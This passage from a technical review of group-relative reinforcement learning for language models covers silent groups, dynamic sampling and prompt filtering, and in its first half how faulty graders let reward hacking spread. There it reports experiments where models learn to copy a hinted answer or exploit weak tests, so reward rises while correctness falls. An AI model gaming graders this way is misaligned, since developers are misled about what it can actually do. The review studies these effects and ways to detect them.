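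- **Hack bias** is the current hacked share multiplied by the squared distance between the average gradient for hacks and the average gradient for correct responses. It is never negative. It is larger where the hacked share is already high, so hard prompts start at a disadvantage.
- **Leakage** measures whether the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct ones. It can have either sign, so it can speed up hacking or reverse it.

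As hacks make up a larger share of passes, correctness falls only if the shift towards hacks outweighs the rise in acceptance. In small simulations that all began with two-thirds of responses accepted, correctness rose throughout when hacks were 10% of passes at the start, rose and then fell when they were 30%, and fell throughout when they were 50%. So when responses share parameters, an exploit that starts as a minority of passes can still overtake correct responses.

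### A language model that learned to copy the hint

Moya and colleagues then tested the idea with GRPO on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. Each prompt gave six digits and a table for replacing every digit with a pair of digits, so the correct answer had twelve digits. The grader checked only the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was a hack that passed the grader with a wrong answer.

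Before GRPO, the model trained on a mixture of demonstrations, of which 30% were correct, 30% copied the hint and 40% had a wrong ending. GRPO then ran for 20 rounds, with two prompts per round and eight responses to each. On test prompts, acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The hacked share of passes rose from 56.2% to 97.8%. These measures moved in the same directions in all five repetitions, and a second mixture of demonstrations gave the same pattern.

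This shows that GRPO can replace correct answers with hacks in only 320 sampled responses, but not that difficulty matters. The grader accepted most responses at the start, the tasks were all of one kind, and the policy had already learned the exploit from demonstrations. Hacks also outnumbered correct answers from the beginning under both mixtures, so the experiment didn't test the case where honest solutions win in the simple model.

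Egashira and colleagues come closer to varying the starting point. They trained models on arithmetic with a grader that also accepted any response containing a chosen phrase, repeating this for many phrases. Common phrases that tended to appear in wrong answers made accuracy collapse. Rare phrases of this kind became even rarer and did little harm, as the simple model would suggest for an exploit that starts out rare.

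Evidence from an ordinary leaky grader is more reassuring. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) used GRPO to train two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python tasks. One was scored by the original tests, about three per task, and the other by about a hundred extra ones. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, but the share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow over 400 steps, and the two versions ended only 0.20 points apart on held-out tasks. Zhang found no sign that the model learned to exploit the tests and concluded that training selected errors it already made.

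*FAPO* (2025) reports a similarly steady share for a milder fault, right answers reached through unreliable reasoning. Such responses made up about 30% of correct responses throughout training, even as accuracy rose. They helped the model improve quickly at first but held it back later.

### How mastery concentrates faulty prompts

Suppose 30 of 1,000 prompts have broken graders. Once the model has mastered 800 of the sound prompts, those 800 no longer provide a learning signal, but the faulty ones still do. The 30 faulty prompts then make up 15% of the remaining 200, up from 3% of the original pool, even though no grader has got worse.

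How much of the learning signal hard prompts supply depends on the type of grader fault. A grader that rejects everything produces only all-fail groups, and one that accepts everything produces only all-pass groups, so neither provides any signal. Egashira and colleagues make the same point about a grader that rejects every answer in a subject area. A wrong answer key can provide some signal. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls a wrong label "active" if the model can produce the matching wrong answer and "inactive" if it can't, and only active labels are ever reinforced.

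When a grader fault does produce a learning signal, that signal can be large. With q = 0.001 and a sound grader, a group of eight is mixed 0.8% of the time. An exploit with h = 0.01 raises this to 8.5%, mostly by turning all-fail groups into mixed ones. *ContextRL* (2026) notes the same effect in training models on images and text, where removing correct answers with mistaken reasoning would leave more groups with no passes. Among very hard prompts, keeping only mixed groups therefore favours those with faulty graders.

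The next table applies this to the remaining 30 faulty and 170 sound prompts, assuming that all 30 faulty prompts have an exploit with h = 0.01.

| Honest pass rate on the remaining 200 | Faulty share of mixed groups, mastered prompts removed | Faulty share, mastered prompts kept at a 99% pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 17% | 9% |
| 0.001 | 65% | 4% |

So the 15% figure is a fair guide to the signal only if the trainer permanently removes mastered prompts or the model almost never fails them. Otherwise, occasional failures on 800 mastered prompts still supply much of the signal.

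Switching to another group-relative method does not filter out bad labels. In tests with 50% wrong labels, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that Dr. GRPO and DAPO did no better than plain GRPO. Yang and colleagues reversed the rewards on some hard prompts and found that giving hard prompts extra weight did not reduce average accuracy, which was 44.1% with the extra weight and 43.5% without it. However, a reversed reward differs from an exploit because it also penalizes every correct response.

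### When the exploit always works

Once every sampled response to a prompt uses an exploit that reliably earns full reward, training on that prompt neither reinforces nor discourages the exploit, because the whole group passes. A group with six honest solutions and two hacks also leaves the hacks as likely as before if all eight responses pass.

Before every response gets full reward and the learning signal vanishes, a hard prompt with a faulty grader can train the model not to attempt the task honestly. If seven responses exploit the grader and one honest attempt fails, the honest attempt gets the only negative advantage, and it is large. This discourages honest attempts in general, because most of them fail on a hard prompt.

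Egashira and colleagues saw training stall in this way when their grader accepted answers that were only roughly right. By about step 50, the grader was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so almost every response got full reward and accuracy stopped improving well below the level reached with a correct grader.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* describes a case where the harm from a faulty grader was mostly that the model failed to improve. The model had to explain why an access-control rule allowed or blocked a request, but one grader checked only the word "allow" or "block". With that grader, the reward reached its maximum almost at once, and 137 of 150 steps gave no learning signal. The true score for the explanations fell from 0.731 to 0.714, which is within the margin of error, whereas training on the true score raised it to 0.871.

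Repairing the grader later may not restart learning. If every response still uses the exploit, the repaired grader rejects them all and the group goes from all-pass to all-fail. With an honest pass rate of 0.001, fewer than 1% of groups of eight would contain both passes and failures.

Egashira and colleagues instead alternated the faulty grader with a perfect one during training. When the faulty grader alone stalled learning, using the perfect one for one step in ten mostly turned the stall into a delay. When it made accuracy collapse, one step in ten only slowed the collapse, but using the perfect grader every second step prevented it. In most cases the model still learned the exploit and combined it with correct reasoning.

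Moya and colleagues prove that the training record would be exactly the same if every pass were honest, because the grader would give the same rewards and the model would make the same updates. The problem therefore can't be detected from the rewards alone. They propose checking some accepted responses independently and pushing the model away from the hacks found, which can work even when every GRPO advantage is zero. In the hint-copying experiment, checking a quarter of accepted responses, about 72 per run, brought correctness to 95.2%.

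### Objections

The hacked share rises with difficulty only if h falls more slowly than q. This should happen with some exploits, such as copying a hint or overwriting the tests, which don't require solving the task. But writing a nearly correct program that passes weak tests takes much of the same skill as writing a correct one. If q and h both fall tenfold, the hacked share doesn't change.

On the other hand, h may rise with difficulty. Rad and colleagues expect tests to become less thorough as problems get harder. In Zhang's experiment, a check of each task's tests before training predicted where wrong programs would earn reward (a rank correlation of 0.80). Controlling for difficulty barely changed this, so leakiness was not just a by-product of difficulty. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) did find shortcuts concentrated in its harder tasks, but it measured this on only one benchmark.

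Another objection is that a model can also learn an exploit that works everywhere from easier prompts. Suppose h is 1% on every prompt in the previous section's pool, which is 60% easy, 20% middling and 20% hard. If each hack is weighted by its average advantage, hard prompts supply about 68% of the push towards the exploit, middling ones 27% and easy ones 5%. In a pool with 80% middling and 20% hard prompts, the middling ones supply 61%. The model could then learn the exploit mostly on tasks it was already learning to solve honestly, and the hard prompts would only be where the exploit was most visible.

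Training on one prompt also affects others because they share parameters, which complicates this analysis. Honest skills learned on prompts of medium difficulty may raise q on hard ones and shrink the hacked share there. An exploit may also spread, but it fails where the grader is sound. If it spreads to a mastered prompt that had stopped giving a learning signal, that prompt produces mixed groups again and the exploit gets a negative advantage. Zero-variance filtering and dynamic sampling keep this check because the prompt can be sampled again, but permanently removing mastered prompts eliminates it.

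## Training logs: how often every response passes

A training run records how many responses in each group passed. Those counts can show whether all-pass groups become more common as the model improves and whether the remaining signal comes increasingly from hard prompts, as the safety argument claims. But many papers publish only the total share of groups that give no learning signal, which combines groups where every response passed with groups where every response failed.

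### All-pass groups become more common

The *DAPO* run trained Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 maths problems, with a group of 16 responses sampled for each. A published curve shows the share of prompts with 100% accuracy rising through training. Bay and Yearick took readings from the curve and found that it levels off below 100%, which they attribute to prompts that the model keeps passing only some of the time. They treat each point as the share of prompts with 32 passes out of 32. If that is right, all-pass groups were more common in training than the curve suggests, because a prompt is more likely to get 16 passes out of 16 than 32 out of 32.

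The curve leaves out all-fail groups, so it can't show on its own that the number of useful prompts in each batch keeps falling, as *DAPO* concludes. The model started near 0% on AIME 2024, a competition maths test, so at first it presumably failed every attempt at many training prompts. As it began to pass some of those prompts occasionally, they would have produced mixed groups. The number of useful prompts fell only if prompts went from mixed to all-pass faster than others went from all-fail to mixed.

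*EP-GRPO* reports a log from a standard GRPO run on MATH, a set of competition problems, with eight responses per group. Of 16,882 training steps, 58.8% had no variation in reward. The log doesn't separate groups where every response passed from groups where every response failed. The share without variation rose from 53.6% in the early stage to 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% in the late stage, though the last 0.8-point rise could easily be chance.

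These are percentages of steps, but they probably hold for groups too. The silent steps used just over 46 million tokens, or about 580 per response if each step held one group of eight, which is a plausible length for a worked solution. Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also logged the two kinds together in *AAPO* and saw the share of zero advantages approach 100% more often late in training.

### All-fail groups become rarer

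Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) published separate counts in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, a study of reusing old responses in training. Their baseline was GRPO without reuse, which they ran on three sizes of Qwen3-Base using 40,306 maths problems from the DeepScaleR-Preview dataset. Each step sampled eight responses to each of 256 prompts. They also tested the untrained models on 5,000 of the training prompts. The table compares those results with the average over the first 200 training steps.

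| Model size (parameters) | All-pass, before → during training | All-fail, before → during | Mixed, before → during |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.02% → 4.8% | 74.2% → 61.5% | 25.7% → 33.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 0.02% → 8.6% | 63.3% → 47.4% | 36.7% → 44.0% |
| 4 billion | 0% → 21.1% | 49.5% → 30.1% | 50.5% → 48.8% |

All-pass groups became more common in every model over this stretch of training, as expected. But the two smaller models had more mixed groups during training than before it, which increased their learning signal, because all-fail groups disappeared faster than all-pass groups appeared. In the largest model, the two changes nearly cancelled out, and the signal decreased only slightly.

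A longer run might produce many more all-pass groups, because the model would practice the same problems repeatedly. By step 200 the trainer had drawn 51,200 prompts from a pool of 40,306, so most problems had come up only once or twice, and the all-pass groups at this stage mostly reflect general improvement. In *Reasoning Arena*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked an 8-billion-parameter model, Ministral-3-8B-Instruct, and found that all-fail groups dominated early and all-pass groups became more common later.

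The share of silent groups that were all-pass also rose with model size, from 7% in the smallest model to 41% in the largest. The share is higher still when the model starts out good at the task. *Visual Parallel Search* (2026), on training a model to find details in large images, reports a run without any filtering in which 35.5% of 800 groups were all-pass, 4.75% all-fail and 59.75% mixed, so about 88% of the silent groups were all-pass.

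An earlier run in the same project discarded 1,048 of the 1,736 groups it considered, or 60%, because they were silent. The two runs also differed in other settings, so the difference from 40% does not show an effect of filtering.

Two runs in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) show how noisy these counts can be. Both trained a model of about a billion parameters for 200 steps on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and accuracy more than doubled in both. The part of the batch that came from mixed groups fell from 184 of 256 to 144 in one run and rose from 112 to 168 in the other. Both runs started from the same model, so the gap between 184 and 112 is mostly due to which prompts were in the first batch, and finding a trend requires averaging over many steps.

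A rising share of silent groups, in which every response gets the same reward, can also be a sign of trouble. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) studies training that rewards shorter reasoning. In its stable runs, the silent share stayed below 35%. In runs that later collapsed, it passed 50% about 200 steps before accuracy fell. That threshold doesn't carry over to other set-ups, since the smallest model in the table had 66% silent groups and still improved. *What Broke & Why* advises developers to log the silent share from the first step. Logging all-pass and all-fail groups separately would be much more informative, because the same total could come from a model that solves most of its prompts or one that fails them.

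### How hard the remaining prompts are

The third claim is about which prompts produce the mixed groups, and checking it requires a log of how many responses passed in each group. Yoo and colleagues give this breakdown for their untrained models and for an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Untrained model (parameters) | Mixed groups | With 1–3 passes out of 8 | With 4–7 passes | Share of mixed groups with 1–3 passes |
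|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 25.7% | 21.2% | 4.6% | 82% |
| 1.7 billion | 36.7% | 29.1% | 7.6% | 79% |
| 4 billion | 50.5% | 40.6% | 9.8% | 80% |
| 8 billion | 61.4% | 39.3% | 22.1% | 64% |

These models already get most of their signal from hard prompts before training begins, because most of the problems are hard for them. The strongest model gets a larger share of its signal from prompts it passes at least half the time. If a single model changed during training the way these models differ by size, its signal would at first move away from hard prompts, which is the opposite of the third claim.

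It could move back later. In the worked example, the share of hard prompts rose because the model had mastered the medium-difficulty ones, and a model that fails every attempt at half its prompts is far from mastering those. Checking this would require pass counts for the mixed groups late in a long run, but Yoo and colleagues report no run past step 200.

Even a complete log of this kind couldn't support the fourth claim, that training on hard prompts rewards more hacking, because the grader counts hacks as passes. If an independent check of the passing responses found more hacks as silent groups became more common, the cause would still be unclear, because the model's ability, response length and familiarity with the grader all change over the same steps. To isolate the effect of the prompt mix, a researcher would have to compare runs that differ only in their prompts.

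### A fixed model on a large set of problems

For comparison, Bay and Yearick used Llama-3.1-8B's recorded pass rates on Big-Math to calculate how often a group would give no learning signal. The results were 59% for groups of four, 44% for eight, 32% for 16, 23% for 32 and 17% for 64. The model failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of the problems and passed all 64 on 7.2%.

The figure for groups of 64 is probably too high. The 64 recorded attempts at each problem form a group of 64, and all of them had the same result on only 11.2% of problems. The formula gives a higher figure because it treats each measured pass rate as exact. A problem with 63 passes out of 64 gets a pass rate of 98.4%, although the true rate may well be lower. The check against the recorded attempts showed that the error is small for groups of eight.

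Some of the 11.2% of problems that the model never solved may still produce a signal with a larger group. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail 64 times in a row about 27% of the time. Bay and Yearick therefore also go too far when they call the 11.2% irreducible, meaning that no group size would produce a signal from those problems.

These numbers describe one model at one moment, and Bay and Yearick say they are not from a training run. Training raises pass rates faster on some prompts than on others, and what the model learns from one prompt can help it with another, so a snapshot can't show whether all-pass or all-fail groups will become more common. The numbers also depend heavily on how hard the problems are for the model. Of the 5,000 prompts tested, the untrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen model failed all eight attempts on half and passed all eight on none.

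### How developers choose and refresh prompts

Developers often change the pool of prompts before and during training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a common filter that keeps only problems the starting model solves 20% to 80% of the time. With eight responses per group, at least 83% of groups on these problems contain both passing and failing responses at the start of training. Some developers also save harder problems for later in the run.

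*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a filter that removes only easy prompts. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the developers sampled eight responses to each prompt from the model they were about to train and dropped every prompt with a pass rate above 62.5%, or at least six passes. Rewards in a group with six passes still have a standard deviation of 0.43, against 0.5 for an even split, so the filter discards prompts that would have taught the model something. It keeps prompts that the model never solved, although the developers halved the number of examples from some puzzle and maths tasks that were especially difficult for the model.

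Permanently removing easy prompts shifts training towards harder ones, but the filter is somewhat imprecise because it estimates each prompt's pass rate from only eight responses. A prompt with a true pass rate of 0.5 has a 14% chance of being dropped, and one with a true pass rate of 0.8 has a 20% chance of staying.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) uses a weak and a strong model to estimate difficulty. It drops problems that the weak model solves consistently. For science questions, where the data and the grader are less reliable, the strong model's pass rate must also be at least 50 percentage points higher than the weak model's. This gap requirement may help against loose graders, since two models that pass a question equally often may both be passing by luck. It would help less against an exploit that the strong model finds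 more often.

*Magistral* (2025) describes how the French company Mistral filtered maths problems in two passes to train its reasoning model of the same name. The developers began with 699,000 problems, of which 501,000 had a suitable format. An existing model, Mistral Large 2, attempted each problem 16 times, and the developers removed those it never solved or solved very often. They trained a 24-billion-parameter model on the rest. This stronger model then attempted the whole original set, again 16 times per problem, and the developers removed the easiest and the unsolved ones, which left 38,000. The second pass mattered because filtering with the first model alone would have discarded many hard problems as unsolvable.

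The developers also dropped problems on which most responses agreed on an answer different from the listed one, because they suspected the listed answer was wrong. This helps keep faulty prompts from building up among those a model hasn't mastered, but it also removes sound problems on which the model is consistently mistaken. In *LongZero* (2026), where a model writes its own questions about long documents, questions that always failed were also often defective on inspection, for example because two documents gave conflicting values for the same thing. *LongZero* keeps a question only if the model has given it both right and wrong answers, which was true of 13.1% of the questions for one model and 17.7% for another.

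During the main training run, *Magistral*'s developers made the data harder as the model improved. They brought back difficult problems that they had filtered out earlier, or removed problems that the model had completely solved. These changes limit the number of all-pass groups, which a fixed pool of problems would produce more and more often as the model improved. Training can therefore move to harder tasks because the developers change the data, regardless of how the advantage formula treats all-pass groups.

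They also tried giving partial credit on coding tasks, in proportion to the tests passed. Over 250 steps with a 24-billion-parameter model, this cut discarded data by two-thirds. The final results were slightly worse, and they went back to pass/fail rewards. They suspected that partial credit could give a false signal about incorrect programs.

*Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a scheme by An and colleagues that refreshes the pool of training problems in stages. At the start of each stage, the current model attempts the whole training set, and the developers keep the problems that are challenging but solvable. The model keeps improving during the stage, so its measured pass rates fall out of date and some of the chosen problems become easy before the next refresh. The paper instead proposes estimating each prompt's difficulty continually and skipping the unpromising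 ones before generating any responses.

To save time and computing, *Olmo 3* reused the prompts filtered for its 7-billion-parameter model to train its 32-billion-parameter model, and relied on a version of dynamic sampling to fill each batch with mixed groups. The larger model could presumably already solve more of those prompts than the smaller one could, but they stayed in the pool.

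## Controlled experiments: dropping and replacing groups without signal

Researchers can't use training logs to separate the effect of groups without signal from everything else that changes during a run, so they train the same model with and without filtering out these groups and compare the results. Published results differ on how much filtering helps, partly because researchers measure the resources used in different units.

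### DAPO's eight-point gain

The best-known result comes from *DAPO*, which starts from plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B and adds five changes one after another. It tests each version on AIME 2024, averaging over 32 attempts at each problem.

| Training setup | AIME 2024 score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| + ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36 | +6 |
| + looser upper limit on raising a token's probability | 38 | +2 |
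| + gradual penalty for overlong responses | 41 | +3 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 | +1 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 | +8 |

Dynamic sampling brought the largest single gain, from 42 to 50. Because it was added last, this gain measures what the finished recipe would lose without it, which is the relevant number for a developer who already uses the other four changes. The gain doesn't measure what dynamic sampling would add to plain GRPO, or establish that it matters more than the other changes.

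The five changes could be added in 120 orders, and some of them probably interact. For example, the looser upper limit keeps the model's responses varied. Without it, the developers saw the responses in some groups become nearly identical, which would make groups without signal more common and give dynamic sampling more of them to replace. Dynamic sampling might therefore add more than eight points at one place in the order and fewer at another.

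The size of the gain is also uncertain. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so eight points is between two and three problems. Averaging over 32 attempts removes most of the randomness from sampling answers, but two training runs with identical settings can still produce different models, and the table gives only one score per setup.

It is also unclear whether dynamic sampling raised the score the model could eventually reach or only got it there sooner. The developers compared training curves from a separate pair of runs in a baseline setting and concluded that dynamic sampling reaches "the same performance faster". If the runs in the table stopped before their scores levelled off, faster learning alone could produce a higher final score.

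Dynamic sampling also puts more mixed groups into every update. Separating this from the effect of filtering would have required a plain GRPO run with a larger batch.

### Fitted ceilings in ScaleRL

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, published in October 2025, tries to separate speed from final performance. Its experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems, with 48 prompts per batch and 16 responses per prompt. Every 100 steps, the researchers measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems they had kept out of training. They then fitted a curve to the results:

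pass rate after compute C = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its eventual gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. A method can raise the ceiling, approach it sooner, or both.

The researchers tested zero-variance filtering and, separately, permanently retiring prompts once their pass rate reached 90%. They retired these prompts because they expected a prompt that had become easy to usually stay easy. In the initial tests, each rule raised the fitted ceiling.

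The result for retirement is somewhat surprising, because the rule stops the model from practising what it does well. The held-out problems were a random sample of the same data, so they included easy ones. If the model got worse at the easy problems, its gains on the others were larger.

The researchers then combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and ran longer tests of 16,000 GPU-hours, each with one choice returned to its original setting. The fitted ceilings were all within 0.02 of each other. The researchers treated 0.02 as the margin of error because three identical runs of the full recipe had varied by up to 0.015 either way. The runs differed mainly in how quickly they approached the ceiling.

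One of these runs left out zero-variance filtering, but none of the listed runs left out prompt retirement, so the small effect on the ceiling was shown only for filtering. The claim in the paper's introduction that these tests validate every component seems too strong for retirement.

There are several possible reasons why filtering mattered less in the longer runs:

- **The initial ceilings were less certain.** The initial tests lasted 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and the fits left out roughly the first 1,500. At the pace the paper gives, that leaves about 13 to 17 measurements for estimating a ceiling the run had not reached.
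- **The original setup was unstable.** It broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of responses were hitting the length limit. Any change that steadied training could look like a higher ceiling. A fix for numerical precision followed the same pattern: it raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in the initial tests but made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model within the full recipe.
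- **Retirement was probably still on.** The run without filtering changed only one choice, so the trainer would still have been removing the prompts most likely to produce all-pass groups.
- **The full recipe scales advantages differently.** It divides them by their standard deviation across the whole batch. Silent groups add zeros, which shrink that standard deviation too. If half the groups are silent, averaging over all of them halves the update, but dividing by the smaller standard deviation brings it back up to about 71%. Filtering then has less to correct.

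None of this tests dynamic sampling itself. When the researchers compared ScaleRL with DAPO's recipe, they used a batch of 80 prompts, dropped the groups without signal and did not refill the batch. More than 48 groups' worth of responses remained, so fewer than 40% of the groups lacked signal. Refilling would have been slow in their system because each machine had a fixed share of the prompts, and the other machines would have had to wait for any machine that had many groups to replace.

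They considered a larger batch a fair substitute for dynamic sampling. If it is, dynamic sampling might well raise the ceiling, since increasing ScaleRL's batch size from 768 to 2,048 raised the fitted ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645. The larger batch looked worse early on because it needed about four times as much compute to make half of its gain.

### Smaller models gained little or nothing

Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. With groups of eight, dynamic sampling did not improve accuracy, contrary to what DAPO's developers concluded. After accuracy peaked at around step 75, the run with dynamic sampling improved less than the run without it.

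Lian also tested the trained models on four general benchmarks, where DAPO without dynamic sampling had the best scores, tying with GRPO on one. But the table leaves out DAPO with dynamic sampling, so the evidence against dynamic sampling comes from the Countdown curves.

DAPO's dynamic sampling rule discards only whole groups, so a mixed group keeps all its correct responses. This casts doubt on Lian's explanation that dynamic sampling may remove all the correct responses to a prompt, making a poor response look good next to even worse ones.

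Lian also found that dynamic sampling raised the objective the optimiser maximises without raising accuracy, and took this as a sign that the objective no longer tracked accuracy. A simpler explanation is that leaving out groups without signal removes zeros from the average, which increases its magnitude even if the model learns nothing more.

*LEEPS* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested dynamic sampling more directly by comparing it with plain GRPO on two maths models, using the same training problems as DAPO. The table shows the three comparisons.

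| Comparison | Model size (parameters) | Training task | Responses per prompt | Change in accuracy with dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | 32 billion | Competition maths | 16 | +8 points on AIME 2024 |
| Liang and colleagues | 7 billion | Competition maths | 8 | +0.4 points on average over six maths benchmarks |
| Liang and colleagues | 1.5 billion | Competition maths | 8 | +1.0 points on average over six maths benchmarks |
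| Lian | 1.5 billion | Countdown | 8 | No gain on Countdown |

These results are compatible. The 32-billion-parameter model could write responses of up to 20,480 tokens, while Liang and colleagues allowed 3,072. DAPO also added dynamic sampling only after making four other changes. And a narrow arithmetic game may not need many varied prompts, so replacing groups without signal would add little that was new to the model.

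The differences in the middle rows are small. On AIME 2024, dynamic sampling raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 27.3 to 32.1, while its score on Minerva-Math fell from 36.8 to 34.2. The averages also appear to come from each run's best checkpoint on these same benchmarks, which makes a difference of less than a point hard to distinguish from chance. These results show only that dynamic sampling helped a lot in one large run and that its benefit was small or absent in three smaller tests.

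### What replacement costs

The formula of Xu and Ding for retrying one prompt has a short derivation. The trainer samples one response, then keeps sampling until it gets the opposite result:

1. With probability p, the first response passes. The trainer then needs 1/(1 − p) more responses, on average, to see a failure.
2. With probability 1 − p, the first response fails. The trainer then needs 1/p more, on average, to see a pass.
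3. Adding the first response gives 1 + p/(1 − p) + (1 − p)/p, which simplifies to 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1.

At a pass rate of 0.1, this comes to about 10 responses.

DAPO's rule doesn't retry the prompt, so the number of responses it needs depends on the whole pool of prompts. If M is the share of groups that are mixed, the trainer generates on average G/M responses for each mixed group it keeps. If every prompt had a pass rate of 0.1, 57% of groups of eight would be mixed, and the trainer would generate about 14 responses for each one it kept. That is more than 10, but it yields a full group of eight to train on.

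Replacing silent groups requires more sampling as these groups become more common. When Xu and Ding trained Qwen3-8B with plain GRPO, the share of responses in silent groups rose from about 60% to over 80%. Replacing all of those groups would have taken 2.5 times as many responses at first and more than 5 times as many later. Xu and Ding point out that papers usually plot accuracy against the number of updates, which hides the extra sampling.

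Liang and colleagues counted the responses directly. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* reports GPU-hours for GRPO and for the full DAPO recipe, so its figure also includes the effects of DAPO's other changes.

| Comparison | Responses, without → with | Training time, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, 1.5 billion parameters | 573,000 → 1,260,000 | 6.8 → 10.4 hours |
| Liang and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 369,000 → 768,000 | 12.1 → 16.4 hours |
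| *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, 1.5 billion parameters | Not given | 528 → 905 GPU-hours |

In the tests by Liang and colleagues, the number of responses more than doubled, but training took only 36% to 53% longer. Generating responses is only part of each step, and discarded groups don't add to the work of updating the model. Lian measured a little over 25% more time per step.

DAPO reports that dynamic sampling barely affected total training time. The paper argues that most of each step is spent waiting for a few very long responses, so generating more short ones adds little time. This holds if all the responses are generated at the same time. If a second batch can start only after the first is graded, the trainer has to wait for the slowest responses twice. Training also took fewer updates, which offset the slower steps.

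The benefit of dynamic sampling therefore depends on which resource is limited. It can reduce the number of updates needed, and in DAPO's case it apparently saved time. But in tests by Liang and colleagues, it scored below plain GRPO after the same number of responses.

### Predicting silent prompts

A trainer could avoid most of this extra computation by identifying prompts that would produce silent groups before sampling any responses. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (DEPO) trains a small language model to predict this from the text of the question, using the rewards that the main model earns during training. After the first 100 steps, the trainer starts skipping prompts that the small model predicts will be too easy or too hard.

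A predictor can keep its errors low by predicting that every question is about average in difficulty, but this would not help find the easiest and hardest questions. DEPO therefore also trains its predictor to rank pairs of questions by difficulty. In the experiments, the predictor filtered out about half of the prompts on average.

On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DEPO raised average accuracy on five maths benchmarks from GRPO's 37.9% to 39.4%, with almost the same number of GPU-hours. The full DAPO recipe reached 39.8% but took 1.7 times as long. Replacing DAPO's dynamic sampling with DEPO's predictor, while keeping DAPO's other changes, gave 40.3%. This is the fairest comparison of the two ways to choose prompts, and it suggests that prediction can work as well as dynamic sampling with much less compute. No run used DAPO without either method, so it's unclear how much either one contributed.

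With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain over GRPO was only 0.3 points on the same training problems. It was 0.8 and 1.5 points on two other datasets, where more prompts were too easy or too hard for the model, so the predictor filtered out more of them.

LEEPS, the method of Liang and colleagues, relies on the results of earlier attempts. It divides the candidate prompts into two sets:

- **Prompts whose latest group was mixed.** The trainer samples from these with a weight of a(1 − a), where a is the share of that group that passed. The weight is highest when half the responses passed.
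- **Prompts that are new or whose latest group was silent.** For these, the trainer looks up similar questions, judged by the main model's internal representation of them, and uses their pass rates to estimate whether a group would be mixed. It gives less priority to prompts it has already tried often.

The trainer then adjusts how many prompts it takes from each set, aiming for about 90% mixed groups. LEEPS scored 39.2% with the smaller model and 47.5% with the larger one, compared with 38.0% and 45.6% for dynamic sampling. LEEPS used fewer than half as many responses as dynamic sampling, and choosing the prompts added only about two seconds per step.

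Keeping the second set matters because a prompt that gives no signal now may produce a mixed group later. When the researchers stopped separating the two sets, all-pass groups rose from 6.3% of the batch in the first 50 steps to 21.9% in the last 50. DEPO has a related weakness. If its predictor wrongly rejects a prompt, the trainer samples no responses that could directly correct the mistake.

These methods also change which prompts the model learns from. Dynamic sampling keeps mixed groups in whatever proportions they occur, while LEEPS favours prompts of medium difficulty. Liang and colleagues found that groups with pass rates between 0.3 and 0.7 made up a smaller share of batches under dynamic sampling than under LEEPS, and they suggest this may partly explain dynamic sampling's lower scores.

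DEPO may also move training away from hard prompts. Average reward during training rose substantially once filtering began, which the researchers attributed to removing prompts the model could not solve. If hacks make up the largest share of rewarded responses on hard prompts that the model rarely passes, both methods would tend to reduce the model's exposure to hacks. This would be a side effect of saving compute, and the model would also lose some of its rare honest successes.

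Xu and Ding avoid the problem by sampling one response per prompt instead of a group. Their method compares the response's reward with a running estimate of that prompt's pass rate, and it samples uncertain prompts more often. On five maths competition benchmarks, its average accuracy was 56.0%, against 55.7% for GRPO. With voting across 32 responses, the gap was larger, at 63.8% against 60.4%. They compared their method with plain GRPO, so the result does not show whether it beats dynamic sampling.

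### Larger groups

Sampling more responses per prompt also reduces the share of groups without signal. At a pass rate of 0.05, about 34% of groups of eight contain both passing and failing responses, compared with 56% of groups of 16. But if the number of responses per batch is fixed, doubling the group size halves the number of prompts in each batch.

The net gain from larger groups depends on how the trainer scales advantages. If it doesn't divide them by each group's standard deviation, Aphale and Liu's formula implies that increasing the group size from eight to 16 raises the expected signal per response by only 7%, whatever the pass rate. Larger groups less often produce no signal at all, but one pass among 16 responses produces a weaker average signal than one pass among eight.

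When GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, doubling the group size raises the average multiplier on the update by about 32% at a pass rate of 0.05 but barely changes it at 0.5. Larger groups therefore shift GRPO somewhat towards prompts that the model passes very rarely or nearly always.

The ScaleRL experiments fit the smaller estimate. Their recipe uses one standard deviation for the whole batch, so silent groups are the main thing that changes with group size. The researchers kept the total number of responses fixed and tried four sizes:

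| Responses per prompt | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.585 |
| 16 | 0.610 |
| 24 | 0.590 |
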